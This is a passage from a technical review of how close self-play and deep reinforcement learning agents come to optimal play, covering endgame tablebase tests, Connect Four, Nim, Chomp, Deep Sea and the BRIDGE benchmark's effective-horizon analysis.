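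The first pattern fits the reinforcement view, which holds that a network is reliable in positions it practised often in training. But Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase and didn't check how often each type came up in Leela's training games. Depth alone doesn't make a position hard for the program. In the longest win of the five-piece ending, which takes 131 single moves, the network immediately finds a winning move and the search never switches away from it.

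### A small game with a plateau

The endgame tests varied the search while keeping the networks fixed. Ahmad and colleagues instead followed one AlphaZero agent through training on a miniature version of Chinese checkers, with a four-by-four board and three pieces a side. The agent trained for 50 rounds of 800 self-play games, with 256 simulations per move. The first player wins this game under perfect play, and a solver supplied the result of all 309,452 legal positions.

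The agent became perfect by the first measure, the result of self-play from the starting position. The first player won every game from the twelfth round on, and from the eighteenth the agent correctly predicted the result of every position it met in its own games.

For the second measure, they gave the agent 1,024 simulations per move and played its first-player strategy against every possible sequence of replies. With an untrained network, the agent already won 88.6% of these lines, because the game is small enough for search alone to win most of them. The figure rose to 95.5% after 10 rounds of training and 98.0% after 20, then stopped rising, with 97.5% after 30 rounds and 97.6% after 40.

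Against an opponent who replies at random, the remaining 2% or so would matter little. But if the agent always plays the same move in a given position, an opponent who knows one of those lines can avoid defeat in every game. An agent can therefore perform well on average and still be exploitable, which is also how Go programs that beat professionals can lose to specially trained opponents.

The plateau is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Ahmad and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its value after round 20, just when progress stopped. At about the same time, the self-play games shrank to around five turns. Every move loses for the second player, so training did not favour moves that delayed the loss, and the first player got little practice against strong defence. A different training schedule or more varied opponents might have changed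 the figure, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't test other network sizes.

The third measure covers all positions, including ones the agent would never reach. The agent almost always chose an optimal move in positions that could arise under its own strategy, but it did worse over the full set.

Tic-tac-toe is an even smaller game, but the network alone doesn't master it. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained AlphaZero on the game and had it play 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent for each of five seeds. With search, it quickly reached the draws expected from optimal play. Without search, its results were considerably worse. However, Grupen sampled moves from the policy's probabilities, so some of the losses may come from moves to which the network gave a low probability.

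The value estimates were wrong even without this complication. The network confidently predicted a loss in some won positions, and the errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. When Grupen started training games from random positions, so that the agent visited every position many times, these large errors almost vanished. This supports the explanation that Haque and colleagues could only suggest, at least in a game with a few thousand positions. Chess has far too many positions for an agent to visit each one many times.

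Grupen also looked for such errors in four-by-four tic-tac-toe by making trained agents play the move they rated worst at every turn. In 100,000 games, this revealed 10,241 endgame positions where all three agents tested had large value errors. An agent using search can play well from the usual starting position despite having many such errors.

### Whole games and imperfect judges

Newer studies of chess and Go networks mostly measure playing strength or agreement with a deeper search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that Leela's policy network, playing without search, had ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is far stronger than most amateurs but weaker than the best human players. With search, Leela competes with Stockfish to be the strongest engine.

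In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), each doubling of the search added about 81 Elo points, enough to raise the program's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 61%. At 600 simulations, the program chose the same move as its own 10,000-simulation search in 72.4% of positions. For Go, *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the network of KataGo, a leading open-source engine, picks the same move as KataGo's 400-simulation search 74.0% of the time.

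These figures look much worse than the endgame results, but they measure how often the short search and the long one disagree, not how often the program makes a mistake. The two searches can choose different moves that both preserve a win. They can also agree on a wrong move, as in the five-piece position where the program chose a drawing move at both 4,000 and 80,000 simulations.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured error rates on the full board, using KataGo with 1,000 simulations to evaluate moves. They counted a move as an error if it was more than three points worse than KataGo's best choice. They compared 200 games between professionals with 200 games from computer tournaments, where the programs ranged from amateur to superhuman level.

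| Positions | Programs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Contested | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Here "contested" means that each game counts only until one side's estimated winning chance first leaves the range from 10% to 90%. Cerioli and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the rows to two habits. Programs that maximize their chance of winning give away points once they are safely ahead, and programs that are losing often play on with hopeless invasions where a professional would resign. The first habit does not lower the reward if the reward depends only on the result, so the 21.0% is a poor measure of how far such programs are from optimal play.

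The second row is a fairer comparison, but it favours the programs because their games left the contested range much sooner than professional games. More of the programs' remaining moves therefore come from the opening, where professionals also make almost no errors. Still, the programs' error rate remained low in games that stayed contested longer, while the professionals' rate rose to 5–10% in the middle of the game.

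KataGo is a less reliable standard than a solver because, when it misjudges a position, it can mark the right move as an error and the wrong one as correct. In the pawn-against-pawn example above, Leela's strong network with 1,600 simulations would have marked the winning advance as a mistake if it had been the judge. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo may favour programs built like it, and that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead neural networks. Programs that misjudge the same positions as KataGo will appear to make no errors there. Comparing moves with KataGo's can show that one group of players errs more than another by its standard, but not how close either group is to perfect play.

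### A test that could settle the question

A more decisive experiment would still use tablebases but vary training, network size and search separately. It would test one network design, built in several sizes and saved at many points during training, with search budgets from zero to perhaps a million simulations, all on the same positions with three to seven pieces. For each combination, researchers would count the moves that change the result, once over all positions and once over positions from the program's own games. They should also play won positions to the end, because Haque and colleagues didn't check how often a program preserves a win at every move but takes so long that the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule.

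If the error rate kept falling by a steady factor with each doubling, for every number of pieces, that would support the optimality view. The shortfall view would be supported if the curves flattened above zero, or if each added piece required so much more computing that the mistakes never disappeared in practice. To test the reinforcement view, researchers would also need a record of how often each type of position occurred in training, to see whether the remaining mistakes are in the rare ones.

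Such a study would take a lot of computing time. Haque needed 30 days to run the queen-against-queen ending at four search settings on one type of graphics card, and the five-piece ending has about sixty times as many legal positions. Testing a random sample of positions would take less time, but a sample is most likely to miss the rarest and most persistent mistakes.

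## Does self-play find the exact winning line? Connect Four, Nim and Chomp

The endgame tests evaluate each position separately, so they don't show whether an agent can keep a winning position from the first move to the last. Testing that requires a game whose result is known from the starting position and a solver that can check every move. Connect Four, Nim and Chomp all qualify, at least on small boards. On the boards described below, the first player can force a win, so a perfect agent playing against itself would win every game as first player.

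### How a solver scores a Connect Four move

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free square of its column. The first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. James Dow Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Connect Four*, the first player wins by opening in the middle column, and after any other opening the second player can at least draw. The notes in *Solving Connect-4* (2021) add that opening next to the middle leads to a draw and opening in any of the four outer columns loses.

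The result rests on computer analysis, but the order in which columns fill explains part of the first player's advantage. When six columns are full, 36 discs are on the board, and the first player has to start the last column and will get its first, third and fifth squares. If the first player needs only the fifth square to complete a line, the winning disc will be the 41st of the game. A win can therefore depend on a threat created twenty or thirty moves earlier.

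The solver in Pons, in *Connect 4 Solver*, gives a positive score to a winning column and a negative score to a losing one. A move that wins at once has the score

(43 − m) / 2, rounded down,

where m is the number of discs already on the board. The score of any other move is minus the best score available to the opponent afterwards, and a draw scores zero. Winning with one's last disc scores 1, winning one disc earlier scores 2, and so on. On the empty board the middle column scores 1, so with perfect play on both sides the first player wins with the 41st of 42 possible discs.

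### Sixty games without a perfect one

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Connect Four with three seeds and examined 60 of its games against itself. The agent chose one of the solver's best moves in 1,700 of 2,165 cases, or 78.5%. Every game contained at least one mistake, and the first typically came on the first or second move.

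A best move here is one with the highest score, so choosing a slower win or a faster loss than necessary counts as an error. In a 39-move sample game from the paper, the solver marked eight moves as errors. Five changed the result, starting with an opening move in the sixth column that turned a won game into a lost one. The other three only changed how long a decided game would last. On the fourth move, for example, the second player chose a win with a score of 1 when a win with a score of 2 was available. The agent matched the solver on 79% of the moves in this game, but 87% of its moves preserved the result.

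The agent trained only on the result, so those three moves have a single-action gap of zero, and 78.5% understates how often it maximized its reward. But the figure also includes many easy moves. In the sample game, the last 17 moves were all correct, and often several columns were equally good.

The amount of training was also small. Kong and colleagues ran 20 rounds of 700 games, or 14,000 games and about half a million positions, while Connect Four has some 4.5 trillion possible positions. They evaluated only the final network of each run, so it is unclear whether the errors were still declining when training stopped.

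### Longer training and a simpler method

AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent* describes an open-source agent that trained on 75,000 games, with 600 search simulations per move. Its benchmark counts a move as a mistake only if it worsens the result. The agent made few mistakes in positions where perfect play would end the game within 14 moves, but it made more in openings and longer-term plans, as one would expect if it learned the game backwards from its end. The tutorial says that the agent's settings received little tuning and that a better agent should be possible.

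Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, left out the tree search. Their agent learns only a value for each position. During training, the target for a position is the best value that the player to move can reach in one step, according to the network's current estimates for the opponent:

target(s) = max over moves a of [ reward(s, a) − V(position after a) ]

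The full formula also multiplies V by the discount factor γ. The agent plays itself, choosing a random move 30% of the time to see varied positions. Boige and colleagues trained it with 20 seeds and compared it with AlphaZero agents that used 32 to 512 simulations. The settings imply that every agent trained on roughly 150 million positions, about 300 times as many as in Kong and colleagues' experiment.

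The agent without search learned more accurate values than any of the AlphaZero agents. Its moves were close in quality to those of the strongest AlphaZero versions, although it evaluated at most 7 positions per move while the strongest version evaluated 512. In direct matches against that version, it averaged −0.09 on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), a slight disadvantage. Using its values in AlphaZero's search, with AlphaZero's own policy, led to fewer errors at every search budget, measured against the solver.

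These tests are more lenient than those in the 60-game study in one respect. The games against the solver started from 406 positions with four discs already on the board, so they skipped the first moves, where the other agents had trouble. Boige and colleagues do not claim perfect play for either method. Their results show that what the network learns from can matter as much as how deeply it searches.

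### Nim's winning rule in binary

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can work out perfect play by writing each heap size in binary and counting the ones in each column. The player to move loses against perfect play if every count is even, and can force a win otherwise.

Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

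| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The counts for eights, twos and ones are odd, so the player to move can win. Only the heap of 9 has a one in the eights column, so any winning move must reduce that heap. Changing its digits in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2. This leaves every column even, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9.

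The rule works because every move changes at least one binary digit of exactly one heap, so a move from a position with all columns even always makes some column odd. Whenever a column is odd, some move makes them all even again. The empty board has only even columns, so a player who makes them all even every turn will eventually take the last counter.

### Why part of a board is no help

Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is unusually hard to learn from examples. Suppose every heap has one counter or none, and one heap is hidden. If the visible heaps contain an even number of counters, the player to move wins if the hidden heap has a counter and loses if it doesn't. If the visible number is odd, the reverse is true. So if the hidden heap is equally likely to have a counter or be empty, seeing all the others gives no information about who is winning.

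In chess, someone who sees three quarters of the board can usually guess who is winning better than chance, for instance by comparing the remaining pieces. Go also offers partial clues, and in both games a neural network can improve its estimate a little with each feature it learns. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available, and its parity rule tells a network almost nothing until the network combines every heap correctly. Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that this breaks the loop on which AlphaZero depends, because a network that evaluates positions no better than chance gives the search no useful guidance, and poor searches then produce poor training data.

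A large board may still be easy to win from the start. Zhou and Riis give the example of a Nim position with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every move after that removes a single counter, so later choices can't change the result. An agent can learn this opening from the outcomes of its games without learning to count. To play well from any position in the same game, for example with the heap of two intact and 37 of the single counters gone, it has to know whether the number of remaining single counters is odd or even. Zhou and Riis call an agent that wins from the starting position a champion and one that plays optimally from every position an expert. These terms correspond closely to weakly and strongly solving a game, respectively.

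### What happened with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim boards whose heaps hold successive odd numbers of counters (1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on). They measured how often the value output had the right sign, positive for a won position and negative for a lost one.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
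| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

In Nim with five heaps, the move with the highest policy probability was clearly better than a random one, but with seven heaps it was hardly better. The seven-heap agent's rating against its own earlier versions rose at first, then stalled after about 420 rounds of training.

The 90% does not establish that the five-heap network had learned the rule. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions with five heaps are lost for the player to move, so a program that called every position won would also be right 90% of the time. With seven heaps, the same program would be right about 94% of the time if all positions count equally, far above the network's 50%. The network's choice of moves is better evidence of whether it had learned the rule.

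With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the five-heap agent gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, which loses. The winning move, taking seven from that heap, received one of the first 65,536 simulations and about nine of the first 4.2 million. Search normally returns to a move if its result looks good, so the network apparently also misjudged the position after the winning move. But more search helped in a six-heap position, where the only winning move had 0.29% of the simulations after 1,024 and 99.1% after 4.2 million. On the starting board with seven heaps, which has three winning moves, the search found none of them in 4.2 million simulations.

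Two further experiments with five heaps investigated the cause. The first replaced the neural network with a table that had a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the method the same. The table's policy was right about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's, while its value estimates were about as accurate as the network's. The second let each player take counters only from their own heaps, which makes parity irrelevant and means the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The network learned this plan within ten rounds.

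The table is good evidence that the network was a problem on this board, although a table cannot generalize and is useless when there are too many positions to visit. The modified game is weaker evidence because, besides removing parity, it replaces a hard calculation with a rule that is the same in every position. That change alone might explain why the network learned the game quickly.

The board-size result has a similar weakness. Seven heaps have 168 times as many positions as five, but the search budget only doubled and the main layer of the network stayed the same size. Adding layers made training unstable. Zhou and Riis say they are not trying to prove that AlphaZero-style methods cannot master Nim. The experiment shows a steep decline at one scale of training, and someone who holds the optimality view could still expect a much larger run to reverse it.

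### Two chess positions

To see whether chess agents have similar trouble, Zhou and Riis built a position for Leela Chess Zero. On the right side of the board, whoever has to move loses. The pawns on the left act like two Nim heaps of three and two counters, from which a player may take only one or two at a time. White wins by taking one counter from the heap of three, which leaves two equal heaps. Leela's policy gave the corresponding pawn move a probability of 20.7% and a losing pawn move 50.4%. But its value output was correctly higher for the winning move, with an estimated winning chance of 90.3%, against 18.4% for the losing one. Search found the winning move after a few simulations.

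The other position came from a game between Leela and the engine Stockfish. White could force mate in five moves. Leela gave the winning first move a probability of 16.5% and a different move 35.9%. After more than a million simulations it still hadn't found the mate, which a conventional chess search would find almost immediately.

Neither position shows that parity is a serious weakness in chess. Search immediately corrected the network's error in the first, and the second is a forced mate with no obvious connection to parity. But the second shows that a strong network can steer a search away from a winning move for a very long time, as happened in the five-piece endgame that Haque examined.

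### Chomp

Chomp is another impartial game, played on a rectangular grid of squares. A player picks a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

In Chomp, the first player can always win on a board with more than one square. Suppose that taking only the bottom right square were a losing start. The second player would then have a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with that same move, which would also have removed the bottom right square and left the same position. This argument proves that a winning move exists without identifying it, so it is an ultra-weak solution of Chomp.

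On a square Chomp board, the first player wins by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then matching each bite the opponent takes from one with an equal bite from the other. The sample games of Kong and colleagues on 9×9 and 10×10 boards follow this strategy exactly, and the plain agent made no mistakes in them.

No comparably simple recipe is known for Chomp on most rectangular boards, so a solver has to work through the positions. Each position behaves like a Nim heap whose size is called the position's Grundy number. A position with Grundy number zero is lost for the player to move, so a correct move leaves the opponent in one. Where a correct move existed, the plain agent made one 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% of the time on a 10×11 board. Its first move was wrong in all 60 games on each board. It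 became reliable only late in the game, when few squares were left.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 78.5% in Connect Four, because the Chomp measure counts every winning move as correct, however slowly it wins, and excludes lost positions. Training was even shorter, with 10 rounds of 700 games.

### Is the limit the training signal or the input?

Kong and colleagues also trained agents with help from the solver. The network, the search and the self-play stayed the same, but an extra term in the training loss rewarded the policy for giving high probability to the solver's best moves:

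loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × solver loss

The weight λ sets how strongly the solver's labels count. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver, first in the agents' own games and then in positions reached by random play.

| Game | Plain, own games | With labels, own games | Plain, random positions | With labels, random positions | Perfect games with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
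| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% | 60 of 60 |

On the 10×11 board, the same type of network that had failed on the first move of every game now played 60 games without a mistake. The network could therefore represent a winning line there, but the earlier training had not led it to one. It still missed about one in six random positions, in a sample of only 35, so this agent is a champion but not yet an expert.

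The labels helped less in Connect Four, where the strict scoring may hide part of the improvement. In one sample game, the agent trained with labels matched the solver for its first 18 moves and then turned a win into a loss. All three of its mistakes changed the result.

The signal may be weak because AlphaZero labels every position with the final result of the game. If a player in a lost position wins because the opponent later makes a mistake, the network learns that the lost position was good. In the plain agent's Connect Four games, this happened in 117 of the 814 positions that were lost for the player to move. However, the share was slightly higher for the agent trained with labels, which played better, so wrong labels alone do not explain the difference. The method without tree search avoids this problem because its target for a position comes from the positions one move later. Its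 more accurate values in Connect Four are consistent with a better signal helping.

Riis has since argued that the input matters too. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) describes a barrier for agents that see only the current position and have a fixed limit on latency, roughly the number of computing steps before they must answer. Showing the agent its recent history is one way around this barrier. Suppose the heaps are 1, 3, 5 and 7, a position with only even columns, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 4. In binary, this changes 111 to 100, which makes the twos and ones columns odd. The agent can see this by comparing the old and new sizes of that heap, without adding up the others. Removing the heap of 3 makes all the columns even again.

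This shortcut works only if the previous position was even. An agent that has played correctly from a winning start can use it, but an agent placed in an arbitrary position cannot. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* distinguishes restoration mastery, which means answering every move out of an even position correctly, from strong mastery, which means finding a winning move wherever there is one.

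Kong and colleagues tried the idea on Chomp by giving the network the last three boards. It did no better, matching the solver on 48.3% of moves on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board. They note that this does not contradict the argument for Nim. A Nim move changes one heap, but a bite in Chomp can shorten many rows, so comparing two boards does not give a simple correction.

The results with solver labels are the strongest evidence that better training can help, but they depend on a solver that can already compute the answer. The method of Boige and colleagues needs no solver during training. They tested it on Connect Four, Hex and artificial games, all of which either give a network more to learn from than Nim does or require no parity rule. It is still unknown whether the method's cleaner value targets would be enough for Nim with seven heaps.

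## How often do standard algorithms reach a known optimum?

Researchers use the solvers for Connect Four, Nim and Chomp to evaluate agents that learn by self-play. Most deep RL agents learn to play a video game or control a machine without an opponent, so comparing them with a known optimum requires other environments. Some researchers design small environments where the optimal behaviour is obvious. Others tabulate short stretches of existing games, and control theorists study a problem whose optimum has an exact formula.

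### One path through a grid

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small experiments that each test one ability of an agent. One of them, Deep Sea, tests exploration. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N×N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right on the way down. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. If the diver goes right at all N steps, it finds a treasure worth 1, so the optimal return is 0.99. Always going left returns 0. Which of the agent's two actions moves the diver right varies at random from square to square but stays fixed during training, so the agent can't succeed by learning to repeat one action.

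Random play finds the treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is one in 1,024 for N = 10, about one in a million for N = 20, and about one in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. The small penalties make learning harder still, because an agent that moves at random loses 0.005 per episode on average, so until it finds the treasure, all its experience favours going left.

Osband and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes on grids from N = 10 to N = 50. Over that many episodes, a diver moving at random finds the treasure about ten times when N is 10, but has a 1% chance of finding it even once when N is 20. An agent passes at a given size if its average regret falls below 0.9 in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes. This test is lenient, because an agent only has to collect the treasure in about one episode in ten to pass.

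Osband and colleagues compared DQN, a policy-gradient method called A2C, and Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well. Its learning time grew smoothly with the size of the grid up to N = 50, the largest they tried, and they expect it to work on larger grids too. Following one network for a whole episode helps because a mistaken high estimate for a distant square can take the diver all the way there, whereas DQN's random actions change direction from one step to the next.

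The grid is small, so the failures of DQN and A2C come from how they explore. With N = 50, the diver can reach 1,275 squares and has two actions in each. The R-MAX algorithm treats every untried action as if it gave the highest possible reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in an environment without chance events, each R-MAX episode either is optimal or includes an action the agent has never tried in that state, so R-MAX needs at most 2,550 episodes here. But it keeps a table of every state, which is impossible in most environments that interest deep RL researchers.

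Later neural-network agents solved larger versions of Deep Sea by tracking their own uncertainty. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), two such methods, each using 20 networks to estimate uncertainty, performed well on large grids. Soft Q-learning, which explores by keeping its actions partly random, did not. An agent in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) solved the 30×30 grid. According to *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020), however, Bootstrapped DQN does much worse on a version of Deep Sea with randomness, and only the paper's own method was close to optimal on both versions.

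Limited memory, like poor exploration, can cause a gap. In another bsuite experiment, the agent sees a signal, either −1 or +1, at the first step and is rewarded for choosing the matching action at the last. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN learned nothing when the episode was longer than one step, because their networks see only the current observation. A2C, whose network had memory, did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that. Osband and colleagues had trained its memory on sequences of 30 steps. More training of the same kind would not have closed either gap.

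### 155 environments with a computed optimum

Deep Sea was designed to be hard, so failures there are weak evidence of how often agents miss the optimum in ordinary benchmarks. The best evidence comes from BRIDGE, a set of 155 tabulated environments that Laidlaw and colleagues built from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid.

The program that builds the tables starts from the first state of an environment and keeps a queue of states with untried actions. It loads a state from the queue into the simulator, takes an untried action, and records the reward and the next state, which joins the queue if it is new. When the queue is empty, the program merges states that show the same screen, give the same rewards and lead to the same successors. One Atari state takes up 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million would fill more than a terabyte without compression. Building and analysing a table took from under a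 minute to about five days.

Laidlaw and colleagues left out any environment with more than 100 million states. To stay under that limit, they shortened the episodes and had the agents make fewer decisions. In most Atari games, each action lasts 30 frames, so the agent acts twice a second, and losing a life ends the episode. Where they could, they also included the same game at several episode lengths. The 67 Atari environments come from only 39 games, and Breakout and Freeway each appear eight times.

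They then trained PPO and DQN for up to five million steps in each environment, with five seeds and two settings of the most sensitive training parameter. During training, they repeatedly tested the agent without random exploration. They counted a run as successful as soon as a test episode earned exactly the optimal return. A PPO run also counted if more than half of its training episodes in one round were optimal. An algorithm counted as solving an environment if at least three of the five seeds succeeded with the better of the two settings.

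| Benchmark | Environments | Solved by PPO | Solved by DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 67 | 37 | 49 |
| Procgen | 55 | 32 | 42 |
| MiniGrid | 33 | 26 | 26 |
| All | 155 | 95 | 117 |

PPO failed in 60 environments, or 39%. DQN solved 24 of those and failed in only two that PPO solved, so both failed in 36. PPO is often the default choice in practice, yet it solved fewer environments than DQN. Five million steps is a short run, though, and their ranking might change with longer training.

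### Learning from random play

Laidlaw and colleagues found that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. The random policy's value for action a in state s is the average return from taking a in s and then acting at random until the episode ends. The greedy agent takes the action with the highest value in each state.

The ten-step corridor shows how that can happen. Stopping at the first step earns 1. Moving right and then flipping a coin at every later step earns 10 about once in 512 episodes and 1 otherwise, for an average of about 1.018. Moving right therefore has a slightly higher value than stopping, at the first step and every later one, so an agent that always chose the higher-value action would walk to the end.

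A small change to the corridor makes the values misleading. If stopping pays 1 at the first step and nothing later, moving right and then flipping coins earns 10/512 on average, or about 0.02, so the greedy agent stops at once. To find that moving right is better, it has to plan at least the first seven moves. That leaves only the last three to chance and makes moving right worth 10/8 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 it gets for stopping.

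PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments (77%) where acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal, and 15 of the other 51 (29%). This property is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of whether PPO solves an environment.

### GORP and the effective horizon

To turn this observation into a theory, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). Its two settings are k, the number of moves it plans ahead, and m, the number of episodes it plays for each plan.

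1. List every possible sequence of k actions from the start of the episode.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that begin with it and continue at random to the end.
3. Average the returns for each sequence, and keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Replay the actions kept so far, and repeat the procedure from the state they lead to, until there is an action for every step.

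Replaying works because these environments have no chance events, so the same actions always lead to the same state. With A available actions and T steps per episode, GORP plays Aᵏ × m episodes for each of the T steps, and each episode lasts T steps. The total is

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The exponent is the effective horizon, H, once k and m have their best values:

H = min over k of [ k + log_A mₖ ]

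Here mₖ is the smallest number of episodes per sequence with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. A learner that tries action sequences blindly needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps in the worst case. The effective horizon H replaces the episode length T in the exponent, so learning is feasible when H is much smaller than T.

In the original corridor, H is between 9 and 10, almost as long as the corridor. GORP with k = 1 needs hundreds of episodes at the first step before one of them reaches the reward of 10. Suppose instead that each right move gives a reward of 1 immediately, and a wrong move gives nothing and ends the episode. The optimal return is still 10, but H is 1. One episode per action is enough, since any episode that starts with a right move returns at least 1 and any other returns 0. H would still be 1 if all the rewards came at the end of the episode, because GORP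 compares total returns. Delaying rewards therefore doesn't make the problem harder for GORP as long as random play often gets part of them.

For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps to reach the optimum. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that the effective horizon is at most 8.1, which corresponds to 18 million training steps. PPO needed about 330,000 and DQN 40,000.

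GORP has no neural network and is far simpler than DQN, yet it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the 155 environments. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran it on full-length versions of seven Atari games. It scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games, and higher than one of them in three more. These scores show that GORP is competitive, but they don't measure how far any of the three algorithms is from optimal.

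### How well the effective horizon predicts success

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four older formulas for the number of steps a learner needs. The first is the worst case above, and the second is the time random play takes to try every action in every state. The third, the effective planning window, counts how many steps ahead a learner must look if it ignores all later rewards. The fourth applies to systematic explorers such as R-MAX. For each formula, they measured the rank correlation with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed in the environments those algorithms solved. They also counted how many of the 155 outcomes the formula predicts correctly if values below some threshold are taken to predict success.

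| Formula | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error factor, PPO | Correct predictions, PPO | Correct predictions, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% | 76% |
| Random play tries everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% | 85% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% | 85% |
| Systematic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% | 77% |
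| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% | 86% |

The effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty for PPO or DQN about as well as running the other algorithm would, given that the numbers of steps the two algorithms need have a correlation of 0.77. It is less useful for predicting the absolute number of steps, where it is typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

The success predictions are less impressive than they look. Always predicting success would be right in 61% of environments for PPO and 75% for DQN. The effective horizon is a clear improvement for PPO, but for DQN it beats two of the older formulas by only one percentage point. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each threshold to fit the same 155 environments they scored it on, and did not test it on new ones.

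The effective horizon also partly predicts the effect of reward shaping. Across 77 modified versions of the MiniGrid environments, with extra rewards for opening doors, picking up objects or approaching the goal, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The effective planning window, an older measure, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

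In some cases the prediction fails because the theory doesn't account for generalization. For the first 30 steps of Pong, the effective horizon gives about five billion training steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rallies. GORP has to learn every step separately.

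### How large the shortfall was

A count of failures doesn't distinguish an agent that earns nothing from one that misses a single point. The appendix to BRIDGE lists the return of random play, the optimal return and each algorithm's final return, so the size of each failure can be measured. The table sorts PPO's 60 failures by how much of the gap between the random and optimal returns the agent closed.

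| Share of the distance covered | Greedy on random play is optimal | Greedy on random play is not optimal |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 | 4 |
| 90% to under 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 50% to under 90% | 0 | 20 |
| Under 50% | 1 | 8 |
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 36 |

The two columns hardly overlap. In environments where acting greedily on the random policy's values would have been optimal, PPO usually failed by earning no reward. These environments include mazes, rooms with locked doors and the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, each with a single distant reward. As in the original corridor, the best action has the highest value under the random policy, but the values differ so little that an agent would need an enormous number of episodes to detect the difference. For Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate from the effective horizon is four trillion steps, even though an episode has only 15 decisions.

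In the other column, PPO always earned some reward. Of the 32 agents that ended below the optimum, the median one covered about 73% of the distance to it. These agents resemble the one in the altered corridor, which can easily reach a small reward but must look several moves ahead to find the larger one. In Kangaroo, for example, PPO earned 200 of 500 points in 30 steps, and in Wizard of Wor 100 of 500 points in 20 steps.

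Breakout shows how the shortfall grows with the length of the episode:

| Steps | Optimum | PPO | DQN | GORP after 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 44 | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| 200 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

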